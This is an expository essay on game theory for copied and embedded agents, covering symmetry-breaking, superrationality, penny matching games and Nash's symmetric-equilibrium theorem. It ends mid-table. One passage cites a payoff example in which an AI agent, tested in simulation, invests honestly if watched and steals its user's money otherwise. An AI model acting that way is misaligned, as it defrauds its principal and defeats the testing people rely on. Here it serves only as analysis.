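# Symmetry-breaking and the physical makeup of players in game theory for embedded agents

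## What does a game leave out about its players?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what one party gets depends on what other parties choose. A game is defined by its players, their options, and the payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The definition leaves out what the players are made of, how they receive their instructions, and how they choose. A player can be a person, a company, an animal or a computer program. Two players can be strangers, or one can be a perfect copy of the other.

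Two players that are exact copies of each other can easily choose the same option, since whatever leads one to an option leads the other there too. For the same reason, they may be unable to choose different options. Symmetry-breaking is any process by which players that start out alike come to act differently. Whether it can happen usually depends on physical details that a game omits.

### A small example

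In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and each must either swerve or keep going. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, analyses a game with this pattern of payoffs, under the neutral labels B and C:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Driver 1's payoff comes first in each cell. Each driver most wants to go straight while the other gives way, and least wants to crash.

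A strategy, or policy, is a rule that gives an option, or a probability for each option, for every observation the player might receive. The drivers in this game observe nothing before they choose, so a pure strategy is just one option, such as "swerve", and a mixed strategy is a probability for each option.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Driver 1 swerving while Driver 2 goes straight is an equilibrium, because Driver 1 gets 2 and would get 0 by also going straight, while Driver 2 gets 7 and would get 6 by also swerving. The reverse, with Driver 1 going straight and Driver 2 swerving, is also an equilibrium. Both drivers swerving is not, because either one could get 7 instead of 6 by going straight.

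The game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium. If Driver 2 swerves with probability $p$, Driver 1 expects $6p + 2(1-p)$ from swerving and $7p$ from going straight. These are equal when $p = 2/3$, so Driver 1 loses nothing by also swerving two-thirds of the time, which makes Driver 2 indifferent too. Each driver then averages 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

### What the table omits

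All of this analysis used the eight payoffs in the table and nothing else about the drivers. Among the things it did without are:

- the hardware that does the choosing (a brain, a committee, a chip) and the program that runs on it;
- how the options reach the player, for instance which one comes first on a menu, which matters a good deal to a program whose rule for breaking ties is "take the first";
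- where the player is;
- what else the player can observe, such as a clock, a number on its own door or the colour of the other car;
- where a player with a mixed strategy gets its random numbers.

The last item can change the average payoff even in this small game. The figure of 14/3 assumes that the drivers randomise independently. Suppose instead that both drivers are machines that run the same random-number generator from the same starting value. Each still swerves two-thirds of the time, so its own strategy is unchanged, but their draws now always agree. They both swerve two-thirds of the time and crash the remaining third, so their average payoff falls to 4.

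Correlation between the drivers' signals can help as well as hurt. As Osborne shows, a device could pick with equal probability among "both swerve", "only Driver 1 swerves" and "only Driver 2 swerves", and tell each driver only that driver's own part. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying yields 4 on average and disobeying yields 3.5. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying is again better. This is a correlated equilibrium, which is a rule for sending each player a private recommendation such that no player gains by disobeying its own. Here it gives each driver an average of 5. The same payoff table can therefore yield averages of 4, 14/3 or 5, depending on the device that generates the drivers' signals, which the table leaves out.

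Game theorists have long worried about what the randomness in a mixed strategy represents. Osborne describes one reading in which nobody randomises. Each driver comes from a large population in which two-thirds of the members always swerve and one-third always go straight, so anyone who meets a random member seems to face an opponent who is mixing. This reading requires the members to differ, so it could not apply to a population of exact duplicates. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) discuss another reading in a set of lecture notes, *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*. Each player acts on some private and seemingly irrelevant piece of information, and the equilibrium reflects "elements missing from the model". Their example is a manager whose decisions depend on what was for breakfast. They object that such behaviour would be fragile, because a change in the price of eggs could upset it, and that anyone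 who relies on this reading ought to specify the missing factors. They add that people who apply the concept rarely do so.

### Why the omission is usually harmless

The table is deliberately bare. In *A course in game theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) call the theory's models "highly abstract representations" of classes of real situations, and say this abstraction lets the theory apply widely. Economists have used Nash equilibrium to study competition between firms and between politicians, and biologists have used mixed-strategy equilibrium to explain the distribution of tongue lengths in bees and tube lengths in flowers. A player can even be a group, provided the group makes one decision.

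The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects would both do better if both kept quiet than if both informed, yet each does better by informing, whatever the other does. Osborne points out that the game is interesting mainly because the same structure of preferences fits other situations, such as two firms setting prices or two countries in an arms race. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many theorists deliberately protect this generality by defining an agent's utility as whatever its behaviour consistently tends to make more probable, so that the theory applies equally to "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country".

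Rubinstein (1991) defends the omission on different grounds in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*. He argues that a good model describes the relevant factors as the decision-makers perceive them and need not match the physical rules of the world.

A more mundane reason for leaving the drivers' bodies out of the table is that the theorist loses very little by doing so. Two human drivers have different nerves, histories and views of the road, so if both waver, they waver separately. This roughly provides the independence that the mixed equilibrium requires, without anyone having to arrange it. The drivers also differ in plenty of ways that could lead one to swerve and the other to go straight.

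When an omitted fact matters, the theorist can add it to the game. Game theorists already do this for the order of moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one table can represent several sequences of play, so when the sequence affects the result, the analyst has to draw a tree that shows it. Two firms that fix their marketing plans months apart still move "simultaneously" if neither knows the other's plan, because what matters is information rather than timing. One could treat the physical makeup of the players the same way and add the number on the door or the shared random-number generator to the game. Rubinstein's criterion seems to recommend this, since players who know that they are copies surely perceive that as relevant. This works well enough for observations and random draws. It is less clear how to add the fact that two players' choices are results of the same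 computation, because game theory assumes that each player's choice can vary while the others stay fixed.

### Alexei and Emmy

That assumption predates game theory and is also made outside it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, illustrates it with two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Nothing in the game can alter his brain, so he can treat himself as an indivisible thing that selects inputs.

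Emmy is playing real life. She is an embedded agent, a physical part of the environment she reasons about and acts on, and she has no controller outside the world. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot hold a full model of it in her mind. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, so she can reason about those parts and modify them. The action she takes is another fact about the world, and since she will take only one, Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it means for her to choose an action that is "better than the rest".

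Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". The standard formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which exchanges actions and observations with an environment that does not contain it. AIXI could not be part of any environment it considers, even in principle, because a computer could run any of those environments but could not run AIXI. Emmy had no equally clear formal counterpart when Demski and Garrabrant wrote, and the attempts to supply one are a separate subject.

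A player in a payoff table is a lot like Alexei, because the other players are part of the world outside. Driver 1 picks a row, Driver 2's strategy determines the column, and the cell where they meet gives the result. The test for a Nash equilibrium likewise holds everyone else fixed and asks whether one player could gain by changing strategy. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an environment sufficiently larger than the agent might contain other copies of the agent, and that this destroys any well-defined channel between agent and environment. They imagine two robots, both Emmys, with the same source code and the same past experiences. Whether the first should act as though her decisions control both robots depends, they say, on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". A payoff table sets this boundary in advance by treating each body as a separate player.

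Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) acknowledge in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that this is a fairly exotic worry for people, but they point out that software is routinely copied, so an AI agent may well face a copy or near-copy of itself. This would happen if two people used the same program to act for them and their interests then conflicted.

### Three kinds of sameness

Game theorists call a game symmetric if its payoffs stay the same when the players exchange places. This doesn't imply that the players themselves are the same, which would involve at least two further claims, one about their programs and one about their physical condition.

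Take two people playing chicken. Their game is symmetric, since exchanging the drivers leaves the table as it was. The people are not alike in any other way that matters here. They have different brains and they learned to drive from different instructors. Nothing stops one of them from swerving while the other goes straight, and their only difficulty is that the table gives no hint as to who should do which. (Whether a theory should nonetheless require both to use the same strategy is a separate and much-discussed question.)

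The players could instead be two delivery robots approaching a narrow doorway from different rooms, with waiting in place of swerving and the same payoffs as before. The robots are copies, meaning that they run the same program, though their inputs, surroundings and random draws may differ. If the program contains the rule "wait if the number on your wall is odd, otherwise go", and the walls read 11 and 12, the robot that sees 11 will always wait and the other will always go, without any communication between them. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, note that agents on a team that share a strategy likewise need not behave identically, because the strategy responds to each agent's state.

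Players that run the same program may also differ in their payoffs and abilities. Emmons and colleagues describe taxis of different types that start in different parts of a town. If every taxi is equally likely to get each type and starting point, writing the program beforehand is a symmetric problem, even though the taxis end up in quite different positions.

The rule about wall numbers works only because the robots have an input that differs between them. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) covers what happens without such an input, and considers a user who tests an AI agent in a simulation before letting it handle their money.

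An agent caught stealing in the simulation ends with 0. One that passes gets 1 by investing honestly and 3 by stealing. Because the agent cannot tell the simulation from the real thing, the case is equivalent to a team of two players who are randomly assigned the two roles without learning who has which. If the players may differ, one can always invest and the other always steal. Half the time the honest player is in the simulation and the thief gets 3, so the average is 3/2. If both must steal with the same probability $p$, the average is $(1-p)(1+2p)$, which peaks at 9/8 when $p = 1/4$. The two versions have the same options and payoffs and differ only in whether the players must be alike.

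These two players could at least make their random draws separately, but exact duplicates cannot. An exact duplicate is a copy in the same physical state as the other player, in surroundings that are the same as far as it can tell. The two delivery robots would be exact duplicates if both had the number 11 on the wall, the same light, the same battery charge, the same memory contents and a random-number generator in the same state, even if their rooms were miles apart or differed in ways that no sensor registered. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021) states the condition in terms of programs, which run identically for all players if they do not communicate, use no private randomness and use no information specific to one player.

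Physical robots would rarely meet that standard. Emmons and colleagues note that two real-world agents cannot occupy exactly the same location, but they expect that virtual agents, such as customer-service chatbots or the nodes of a computing cluster, may well start from identical conditions. If two such duplicates play chicken, they either both swerve or both crash. They can reach only two of the four cells in the payoff table, and the game's two pure equilibria are in the other two.

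## Why can two exact copies match each other but not differ?

### Hofstadter's argument for cooperation

A player who is certain that the other will make the same choice can ignore every outcome in which their choices differ. Hofstadter used this idea in June 1983 to argue for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument appears in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a collection of his *Scientific American* columns.

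Hofstadter had written to twenty friends and asked each for a single letter, C for "cooperate" or D for "defect", which would count as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. If two people both cooperated, each would get \$3, and if both defected, each would get \$1. If only one defected, the defector would get \$5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would get \$57 if all twenty cooperated and \$19 if all twenty defected, yet any one person would do better by defecting, whatever the others did. One friend, Sidney Nagel, wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, because he thought his choice would not affect anyone else's.

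Hofstadter agreed that one player's choice has no effect on the others' choices, but he thought this didn't matter. Two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Likewise, if reasoning alone settles what to do in the dilemma, everyone who reasons correctly will make the same choice. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and each player gets a higher payoff if everyone cooperates. Hofstadter called players superrational if they are rational, count on the others to be rational, count on the others to count on this, and so on. Under superrationality, a rational player should assume that equally rational players in the same position will choose as it does.

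Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, which gave the defectors \$43 each and the cooperators \$15. The result is little evidence for or against the argument, since twenty different people needn't reason alike, and Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed how rational everyone was. His premise that the players reason alike is much safer for exact duplicates. They don't even have to reason well, because if one miscalculates 507 divided by 13 as 49, so does the other.

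He also considered players who randomise. If both players in a two-person dilemma cooperate with the same probability $p$, each expects

$$3p^2 + 5p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 3p - p^2.$$

This rises steadily from 1 at $p = 0$ to 3 at $p = 1$, so superrational players cooperate rather than randomize.

In another of Hofstadter's examples, the Platonia dilemma, being alike hurts the players. An oil trillionaire invites twenty leading thinkers to send a telegram, and will pay a billion dollars to the sender if exactly one telegram arrives. The thinkers cannot contact one another, and nobody wins if they all send one or all refrain. Here Hofstadter did recommend dice. If each of $N$ players sends a telegram with probability $p$, the chance that exactly one arrives is $Np(1-p)^{N-1}$, which is highest at $p = 1/N$. That gives about 38% for twenty players, about 37% for very large groups, and 50% for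 two players.

Some readers objected that a player whose die comes up wrong has nothing to lose by sending the telegram anyway. Hofstadter answered that such a player never really decided to follow the die. If all twenty reasoned that way, twenty telegrams would arrive. His solution also assumes that the dice fall independently, which is reasonable for twenty people in separate houses.

Hofstadter never turned these ideas into a general theory. The encyclopedia entry *Superrationality* on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss decision theory, infers from his examples that a player in a symmetric game should reason as if they controlled the other player's policy. Fourny (2017) gave a formal version for symmetric games and named the resulting combinations of strategies "Hofstadter equilibria".

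### Two penny games

The Platonia dilemma differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma in many ways, so it is hard to tell from these two cases what makes likeness a help in one and a hindrance in the other. A contributor to the same forum who writes as Bunthut found a much closer pair. Bunthut's *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes two games in which a player and its exact copy each choose heads or tails. In the matching game, both win if they choose the same option and get nothing otherwise:

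| Matching game | Copy 2: heads | Copy 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1: heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Copy 1: tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the mismatching game, both win if they choose different options and get nothing otherwise:

| Mismatching game | Copy 2: heads | Copy 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1: heads** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Copy 1: tails** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If we swap the names "heads" and "tails" for Copy 2 but not for Copy 1, the matching game becomes the mismatching game. Classical game theory treats the two as the same game with different labels. Each has two pure equilibria in which the players always win, and one mixed equilibrium in which both randomise evenly and win half the time.

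In the matching game, a player facing its exact copy can reason that the copy will do whatever it does. It can then pick heads "because its first alphabetically or some other silly consideration", as Bunthut puts it, and win. In the mismatching game, the same reasoning shows that any definite choice loses, so the best the player can do is toss a coin and hope that the copy's coin lands the other way.

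The arithmetic is short. Suppose that both copies choose heads with probability $p$ and that their random draws are independent. They match if both get heads or both get tails, which has probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This reaches 1 when $p$ is 0 or 1. They differ with probability

$$2p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2,$$

which never exceeds 1/2, because the squared term can only subtract. If the copies instead share their random draws, like the two machines in the game of chicken, they always match and never differ, whatever $p$ is.

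| Chance of heads | Match, independent draws | Differ, independent draws | Match, shared draws | Differ, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 or 3/4 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The equivalence between the games breaks down when the players must be copies, but the payoffs are not the cause. Suppose instead that the players need not be copies, and let Player 1 choose heads with probability $p$ and Player 2 with probability $q$. If they choose independently, they match with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$ and differ with probability $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. Renaming Player 2's options replaces $q$ with $1-q$, which turns the first expression into the second, so the two games have the same payoffs up to that renaming.

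The renaming changes the extra condition that holds for copies from $q = p$ to $q = 1-p$. Two players bound by the new condition could differ every time but could match with probability at most 1/2, which is the reverse of what copies can do. So a renaming applied to both the condition and the payoffs would change nothing. The puzzle arises because the payoff table omits the condition.

### Does superrational reasoning depend on names?

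Bunthut concludes that superrationality, and any generalisation of it, must treat options differently depending on their names, and that this is "unfixable in principle". The conclusion is addressed to people who hoped such a theory would resolve problems in game theory, for instance by guaranteeing that rational players reach an outcome that no other outcome improves on for everyone. In the mismatching game, exact copies never reach such an outcome if they share their randomness, and reach it at most half the time if they don't.

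The calculation is right, but the conclusion needs some qualification, partly because the problem doesn't affect every symmetric game. Even if someone relabeled Copy 2's options in the Prisoner's Dilemma "A" and "B", a superrational player could still work out from the payoffs which one is cooperation. Exchanging the players leaves the payoffs the same only if one player's cooperation is paired with the other's. In the penny games, exchanging the players leaves the payoffs the same whether heads is paired with heads or with tails. "Choose what the other player chooses" therefore has no definite meaning in these games until something other than the payoffs settles which options count as the same. In Hofstadter's main example, the payoffs do settle this.

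The outcome depends on how identical physical acts become entries in the payoff table, so "names" also isn't quite the right word for what matters. Suppose each copy sits in a room with two unmarked buttons. In Copy 1's room the left button records heads. In Copy 2's room somebody has crossed the wires, so the left button records tails. Neither copy can tell, and both press left. The record shows one heads and one tails, so these copies win the mismatching game every time and lose the matching game every time. They are still exact duplicates, they have no names to reason about, and the payoff tables are the ones above. Bunthut's own explanation suggests the same view, because it traces the puzzle to replacing a physical symmetry with a theoretical one, when "physical symmetry can pay attention to the detailed makeup of symbols".

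The names of the options do matter to players who share good reasoning without being duplicates, as Hofstadter described his ideal thinkers. They will all accept any valid argument, but no valid argument favors heads over tails unless alphabetical order counts as a reason. An exact copy matches its original anyway, because it shares the original's bad reasons too. If the ideal thinkers may not use names, the most each can do is toss a coin, and they win half the time in both games. Their choices then no longer depend on names, but they give up a sure win in the matching game. Theorists who adopt indifference to names as an axiom accept that loss.

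### Are they really the same game?

One commenter on Bunthut's post denied that the two games were equivalent. Mathematicians normally call two objects equivalent only if some mapping between them preserves all the relevant structure. For example, a ring is a system of elements that can be added and multiplied, in which 0 and 1 play special roles. Swapping the names 0 and 1 and leaving everything else alone does not produce an equivalent ring. If "which of your options is the same as which of mine" is part of a game's structure, then renaming one player's options changes the game, so it's no surprise that the answer changes too.

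Bunthut replied that this explains nothing, because one can always add to the structure whatever makes a difference. Somebody who claimed that the correct move in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on sunspots could defend the claim in the same way, by saying that two dilemmas with different sunspots are different games.

This is a fair complaint about the defence as the commenter stated it, but the condition $q = p$ differs from sunspots. It follows from what the players are and limits which outcomes they can reach, whereas nobody has a reason to think that sunspots affect what the players can achieve. It seems reasonable, then, to put the condition into the game. But this added structure is a fact about the players' physical makeup, and an analyst who sees only the payoff table cannot recover it.

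Another commenter called the question "what if I say heads and my copy says tails" incoherent and out of place in superrational reasoning. Without randomness, exact copies can reach only the two outcomes in which they agree. Both outcomes give a payoff of 1 in the matching game and 0 in the mismatching game. The commenter argued that the games seem to differ because people ask about an outcome the copies cannot reach.

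Bunthut answered that a game can be described using only "if" statements, which can be true even when their condition is impossible, just as it is true that if 1 + 1 = 3, the circle can be squared. But by that reasoning, "if we differ, we each get 100" would be true whatever number replaced 100, so nothing would determine the payoff in that cell. A better answer is that the cell describes how whoever runs the game would pay players who differ, whether or not these particular players ever do.

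### What distributed computing already knew

A commenter with a background in distributed computing, the study of many processors working on a task together, was not surprised by the puzzle. That field has long distinguished agreement, where all the processors must settle on the same value, from symmetry-breaking, where they must take different roles. The two problems are not equivalent if the processors run the same algorithm and can't communicate. The commenter thought Bunthut was claiming that they were equivalent, and that rationality should therefore solve both if it could solve either.

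Bunthut denied claiming this. The post criticized a family of decision theories in which an agent reasons as though it controlled every instance of its algorithm. Bunthut wanted to show that these theories would not produce a "neat" game theory, and that they did worse than classical game theory in this respect. When the commenter asked how classical game theory was neater, Bunthut replied that changing the labels makes no difference there.

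Classical game theory allows players to act differently by letting each player's strategy vary freely, which exact copies can't do. The distributed-computing approach seems more useful here because it makes the relevant physical facts part of the problem. A standard symmetry-breaking task is leader election, in which equally capable processes must select exactly one of themselves. *Distributed Agreement* (Krzyzanowski, 2021), a set of course notes, explains that the usual algorithms assume every process has a unique ID, such as a process number combined with its machine's address. One way to pick the leader is to take the highest ID. The processes can all run the same code because their IDs differ. Without IDs, they can use independent coin tosses to elect a leader if they can also exchange messages.

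### Are the players the same as far as they can tell?

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, agreed with Bunthut that the reasoning could be correct in both games, given certain details, but drew a different lesson. Game theorists are normally comfortable saying that the labels on the options and the numbering of the players don't matter, and they don't normally worry about players who cannot tell which player they are. Demski thought the important question was whether the two players are "physically precisely the same (including environment), at least insofar as the players can tell". If they are, it is hard for them to choose differently. If each can see its own number, Player 1 can choose option 1 and Player 2 option 2. Demski also saw this as a reason to prefer correlated equilibria to Nash equilibria.

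Bunthut accepted the description and confirmed that the copies in the post were the same in this sense, because only then is there "a guarantee of equal policy, from which people try to generalize". Bunthut added that if the players can see their numbers, twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma needn't choose alike either. Seeing their numbers therefore lets the copies choose differently in the mismatching game, but it also undermines the simplest argument that they will cooperate in the dilemma.

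Copies that can see different numbers are no longer guaranteed to make the same choice, but they still have the same policy, like the delivery robots with different numbers on their walls. In the mismatching game, the policy "heads if my number is 1, tails if it is 2" wins every time. In the dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs, "cooperate whatever my number" gives each copy \$3, while a policy that makes one copy cooperate and the other defect gives them an average of \$2.50. A programmer who wanted the highest average payoff and didn't know which copy would be which would break the symmetry in the first game and keep it in the second. The payoff table doesn't settle whether a copy that has already seen its number should still reason like the programmer.

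## Must the players of a symmetric game play alike?

In classical game theory, two players in exactly the same position may use different strategies, and in both pure equilibria of chicken they must. But every finite game also has at least one equilibrium in which players in the same position use the same strategy. Some theorists argue that only such an equilibrium can be the solution of a symmetric game.

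### Exchanging players and options

So far "symmetric" has meant that the payoffs stay the same when the players exchange places. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, used a broader idea that lets options change places too. A symmetry in this sense is a rearrangement of all the options in a game. It must send all of one player's options to a single player, so that rearranging the options also rearranges the players, and it must preserve payoffs. If the rearrangement $\phi$ turns a combination of choices $a$ into $\phi(a)$ and sends player $i$ to the position of player $\pi(i)$, then

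$$u_i(a) = u_{\pi(i)}(\phi(a)),$$

where $u_i$ is the payoff to player $i$.

Chicken has one symmetry besides the trivial one that changes nothing. It exchanges the drivers and leaves the actions, swerving and going straight, as they are. The matching penny game has three nontrivial symmetries, since one can exchange the players, swap heads and tails for both players at once, or do both. The mismatching game has the same symmetries, because a rearrangement that keeps matched pairs matched also keeps mismatched pairs mismatched.

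Players can be symmetric in Nash's sense even if they want opposite things. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Call the first player's options up and down and the second player's left and right. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* gives the symmetry up → left → down → right → up, which swaps the players and reverses one player's options to compensate. Matching Pennies is not symmetric by the older, stricter definition that von Neumann and Morgenstern used in 1944, under which the players can swap places but the options must keep their names.

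### Nash's theorem

A combination of strategies respects a symmetry if applying the symmetry leaves the combination unchanged. In chicken, this means both drivers swerve with the same probability. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries.

The proof uses a rule for adjusting strategies. Take any combination of mixed strategies. For each option $a$ of a given player, let $g_a$ be what the player would gain by switching to $a$ while everyone else stays put, or zero if the switch would not help. Then change the probability $p_a$ of that option to

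$$p_a' = \frac{p_a + g_a}{1 + \sum_b g_b},$$

where the sum runs over all of the player's options. The rule shifts probability towards options that do better than the player's current average.

In an equilibrium every gain is zero, so the rule changes nothing. Conversely, suppose the rule changes nothing. At least one of the options that a player actually uses does no better than the player's average, so its gain is zero. If any other option had a positive gain, the denominator would exceed 1 and the first option's probability would shrink. So nobody can gain by switching, and the combination is an equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a combination exists, because any continuous rule that maps a solid region without holes into itself leaves some point fixed.

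To get a symmetric equilibrium, Nash applied the same argument to a smaller region, the combinations that respect every symmetry. It isn't empty, because it contains the combination in which everyone gives all their options equal probability. It has no holes, because the average of any two combinations in it is also in it. The adjustment rule never leads out of it, because the rule doesn't depend on names, so players in the same position who start with the same strategy make the same adjustment. Brouwer's theorem therefore gives a fixed point inside the smaller region.

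Chicken with the payoffs used earlier (6 each if both swerve, 7 and 2 if only one does, 0 for a crash) illustrates this on a line of swerving probabilities, from 0 (both always go straight) to 1 (both always swerve). If both always go straight, a driver would gain 2 by swerving, so the rule raises the probability from 0 to 2/3. If both always swerve, a driver would gain 1 by going straight, so the rule lowers the probability from 1 to 1/2. A continuous rule that moves the bottom of the line up and the top down must leave some point in between unchanged. Here that point is a swerving probability of 2/3, which is the mixed equilibrium.

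The rule is only a device for the proof. Nothing in the theorem implies that actual players would adjust their strategies this way.

### Chicken with a worse crash

*Computing Game Symmetries* uses a version of chicken in which crashing is much worse than giving way:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

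If Driver 1 swerves and Driver 2 goes straight, Driver 1 gets −1 and would get −10 by going straight as well. Driver 2 gets 1 and would get 0 by swerving. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and so is the outcome with the roles reversed. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver swerves with the same probability $p$. Swerving then gives $-(1-p)$ on average, and going straight gives $p - 10(1-p)$. These are equal when $p = 0.9$, so each driver expects −0.1, and they crash in one encounter out of a hundred on average.

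The two pure equilibria give the drivers an average payoff of 0, slightly more than the symmetric one. Nash's definitions allow these equilibria because the two drivers are distinct from the start. A game is a set of "players, or positions", each with its own options and payoffs, and each participant acts independently. Driver 1 and Driver 2 are separate entries before either decides anything, so "Driver 1 swerves and Driver 2 goes straight" is a valid combination. The only other requirement is that it pass the test for a Nash equilibrium, which it does.

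That test leaves open how two drivers who have never met would arrive at this equilibrium rather than its mirror image. Nash's paper already treats this as a separate matter, calling a game solvable only if the players can mix parts from different equilibria and still end up in an equilibrium. Chicken fails this condition, because two drivers who each play the "straight" part of a different equilibrium will crash. One of Nash's examples of an unsolvable game is a harsher matching game, in which each player gets 1 if they match and loses 10 if they differ. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) says that when there are several equilibria, "the theory alone does not predict which will occur".

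In chicken, drivers who each guess which asymmetric equilibrium to play can do much worse than the −0.1 they expect from the symmetric one. *Computing Game Symmetries* points out that if each driver picks the asymmetric equilibrium that is best for that driver, both go straight and both get −10. If each instead picks one of the two equilibria by tossing a coin, they crash a quarter of the time and each expects −2.5.

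Two identical strategies can do better than either figure, since each driver gets 0 if both always swerve. This isn't an equilibrium, because either driver could get 1 by going straight while the other swerves. Exact duplicates can't do this, because if one goes straight, so does the other. Symmetric equilibrium therefore doesn't quite describe what copies do, because it tests the players' shared strategy by supposing that one of them departs from it alone.

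### The case for requiring symmetry

Harsanyi and Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), tried to select a single equilibrium as the solution of each game, which Nash had not done. They wanted the choice to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not its setting. These two demands force the solution of a symmetric game to be symmetric. Suppose a theory selected "Driver 1 swerves, Driver 2 goes straight". Exchanging the drivers' names leaves the payoff table unchanged, so the theory must select the same solution again. But now the driver who swerved before goes straight. The theory therefore either has two solutions or depends on who is called Driver 1. Only an equilibrium that stays the same under the exchange avoids this, and Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists.

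The demand is strong because it also rules out clues that most people would use. Suppose two players each choose whether to insist or give way. If only one insists, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. Otherwise, both get nothing. Before the game, Player 1 may take a sure payoff of 2 and leave. If Player 1 stays, Player 2 might well conclude that Player 1 is hoping for 3, and give way. Harsanyi and Selten do not allow this inference. The game that remains after Player 1 stays is symmetric, and its solution may depend only on its own structure, so each player insists with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of 3/4. A rational Player 1 would have taken the 2, so Player 2 must regard staying as a mistake.

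The order of moves can be a clue of the same kind. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* discusses a game that stays the same when its two players swap places, but loses this symmetry when written as a sequence of moves. One equilibrium seems more likely if everyone knows that Player 1 moves first, and another if everyone knows that Player 2 does. A theory based only on the payoff table can't take this order into account.

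*Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2008) gives a more practical argument for symmetry. Four people sit around a table with four identical objects on it, and each must choose one without talking to the others. They get \$12 each if they all choose the same object, and nothing otherwise. One of them asks a game theory consultant for advice. The consultant labels the objects A, B, C and D and writes down the payoffs. She could recommend A, but that is only her label for, say, the object at her client's top left. Another player's consultant would call her own client "player 1" and might use "A" for a different object. The only advice that doesn't depend on how the consultant wrote the game down is to choose each object with probability 1/4 and expect the others to be told the same. All four players then choose the same object with probability 1/64.

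Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, had earlier built a restriction of this kind into a model of players who meet repeatedly and use past rounds to coordinate. Each player must treat options alike if nothing distinguishes them, and players must use identical strategies if nothing distinguishes their positions. Crawford and Haller call the strategy combinations that meet these conditions "attainable" and suppose that the players choose the best of them. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, describe the restriction as the assumption that the players have no common language.

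If the players do have a common language, every combination is attainable, so on this hypothesis they coordinate in the first round. Goyal and Janssen object that this assumes too much, because "both choose heads" and "both choose tails" are equally good plans. A well-meaning player looking for a plan that is best for both can settle on heads while an equally well-meaning partner settles on tails. Names let the players describe the plans, but Goyal and Janssen think the players must also already share a convention for picking one.

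### What shared labels change

Labels still help a great deal. Suppose one of the four objects on the table has a different shape from the rest. All four consultants can now identify it, whatever they call it. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics show that "choose the odd one" becomes admissible advice, and players who follow it always win, even if they have never seen such objects before. If two objects have one shape and two have the other, a label helps only if the players already agree on which shape comes first. Otherwise neither shape stands out, because each appears twice, and the consultants again recommend choosing each object with probability 1/4.

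A difference in payoffs can also serve as a label. *Computing Game Symmetries* describes two players who each name a colour. If they both name yellow, blue or green they get 12 each, if they both name red they get 10 each, and if they name different colours they get nothing. The players can't tell the three better colours apart, so aiming for 12 succeeds one time in three and yields 4 on average. Red is the only colour with its payoff, so both should choose it and get 10. A device that picked one of the three better colours at random and told both players would get them 12 without favouring any colour, so the symmetry lowers their payoff here because they can only randomise independently.

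Changing the payoffs of yellow, blue and green to 11.9, 12 and 12.1 would solve the problem in principle, since each colour would then have a different payoff. But *Computing Game Symmetries* cites an argument by Eric van Damme that the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs may be reason enough for both players to choose red anyway.

It can be surprisingly hard to see which options really are interchangeable. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics give an example in which Player 1 chooses the row and Player 2 the column. Both players always get the same payoff, so each cell shows it once:

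| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 6 | 7 |
| **M** | 10 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 |

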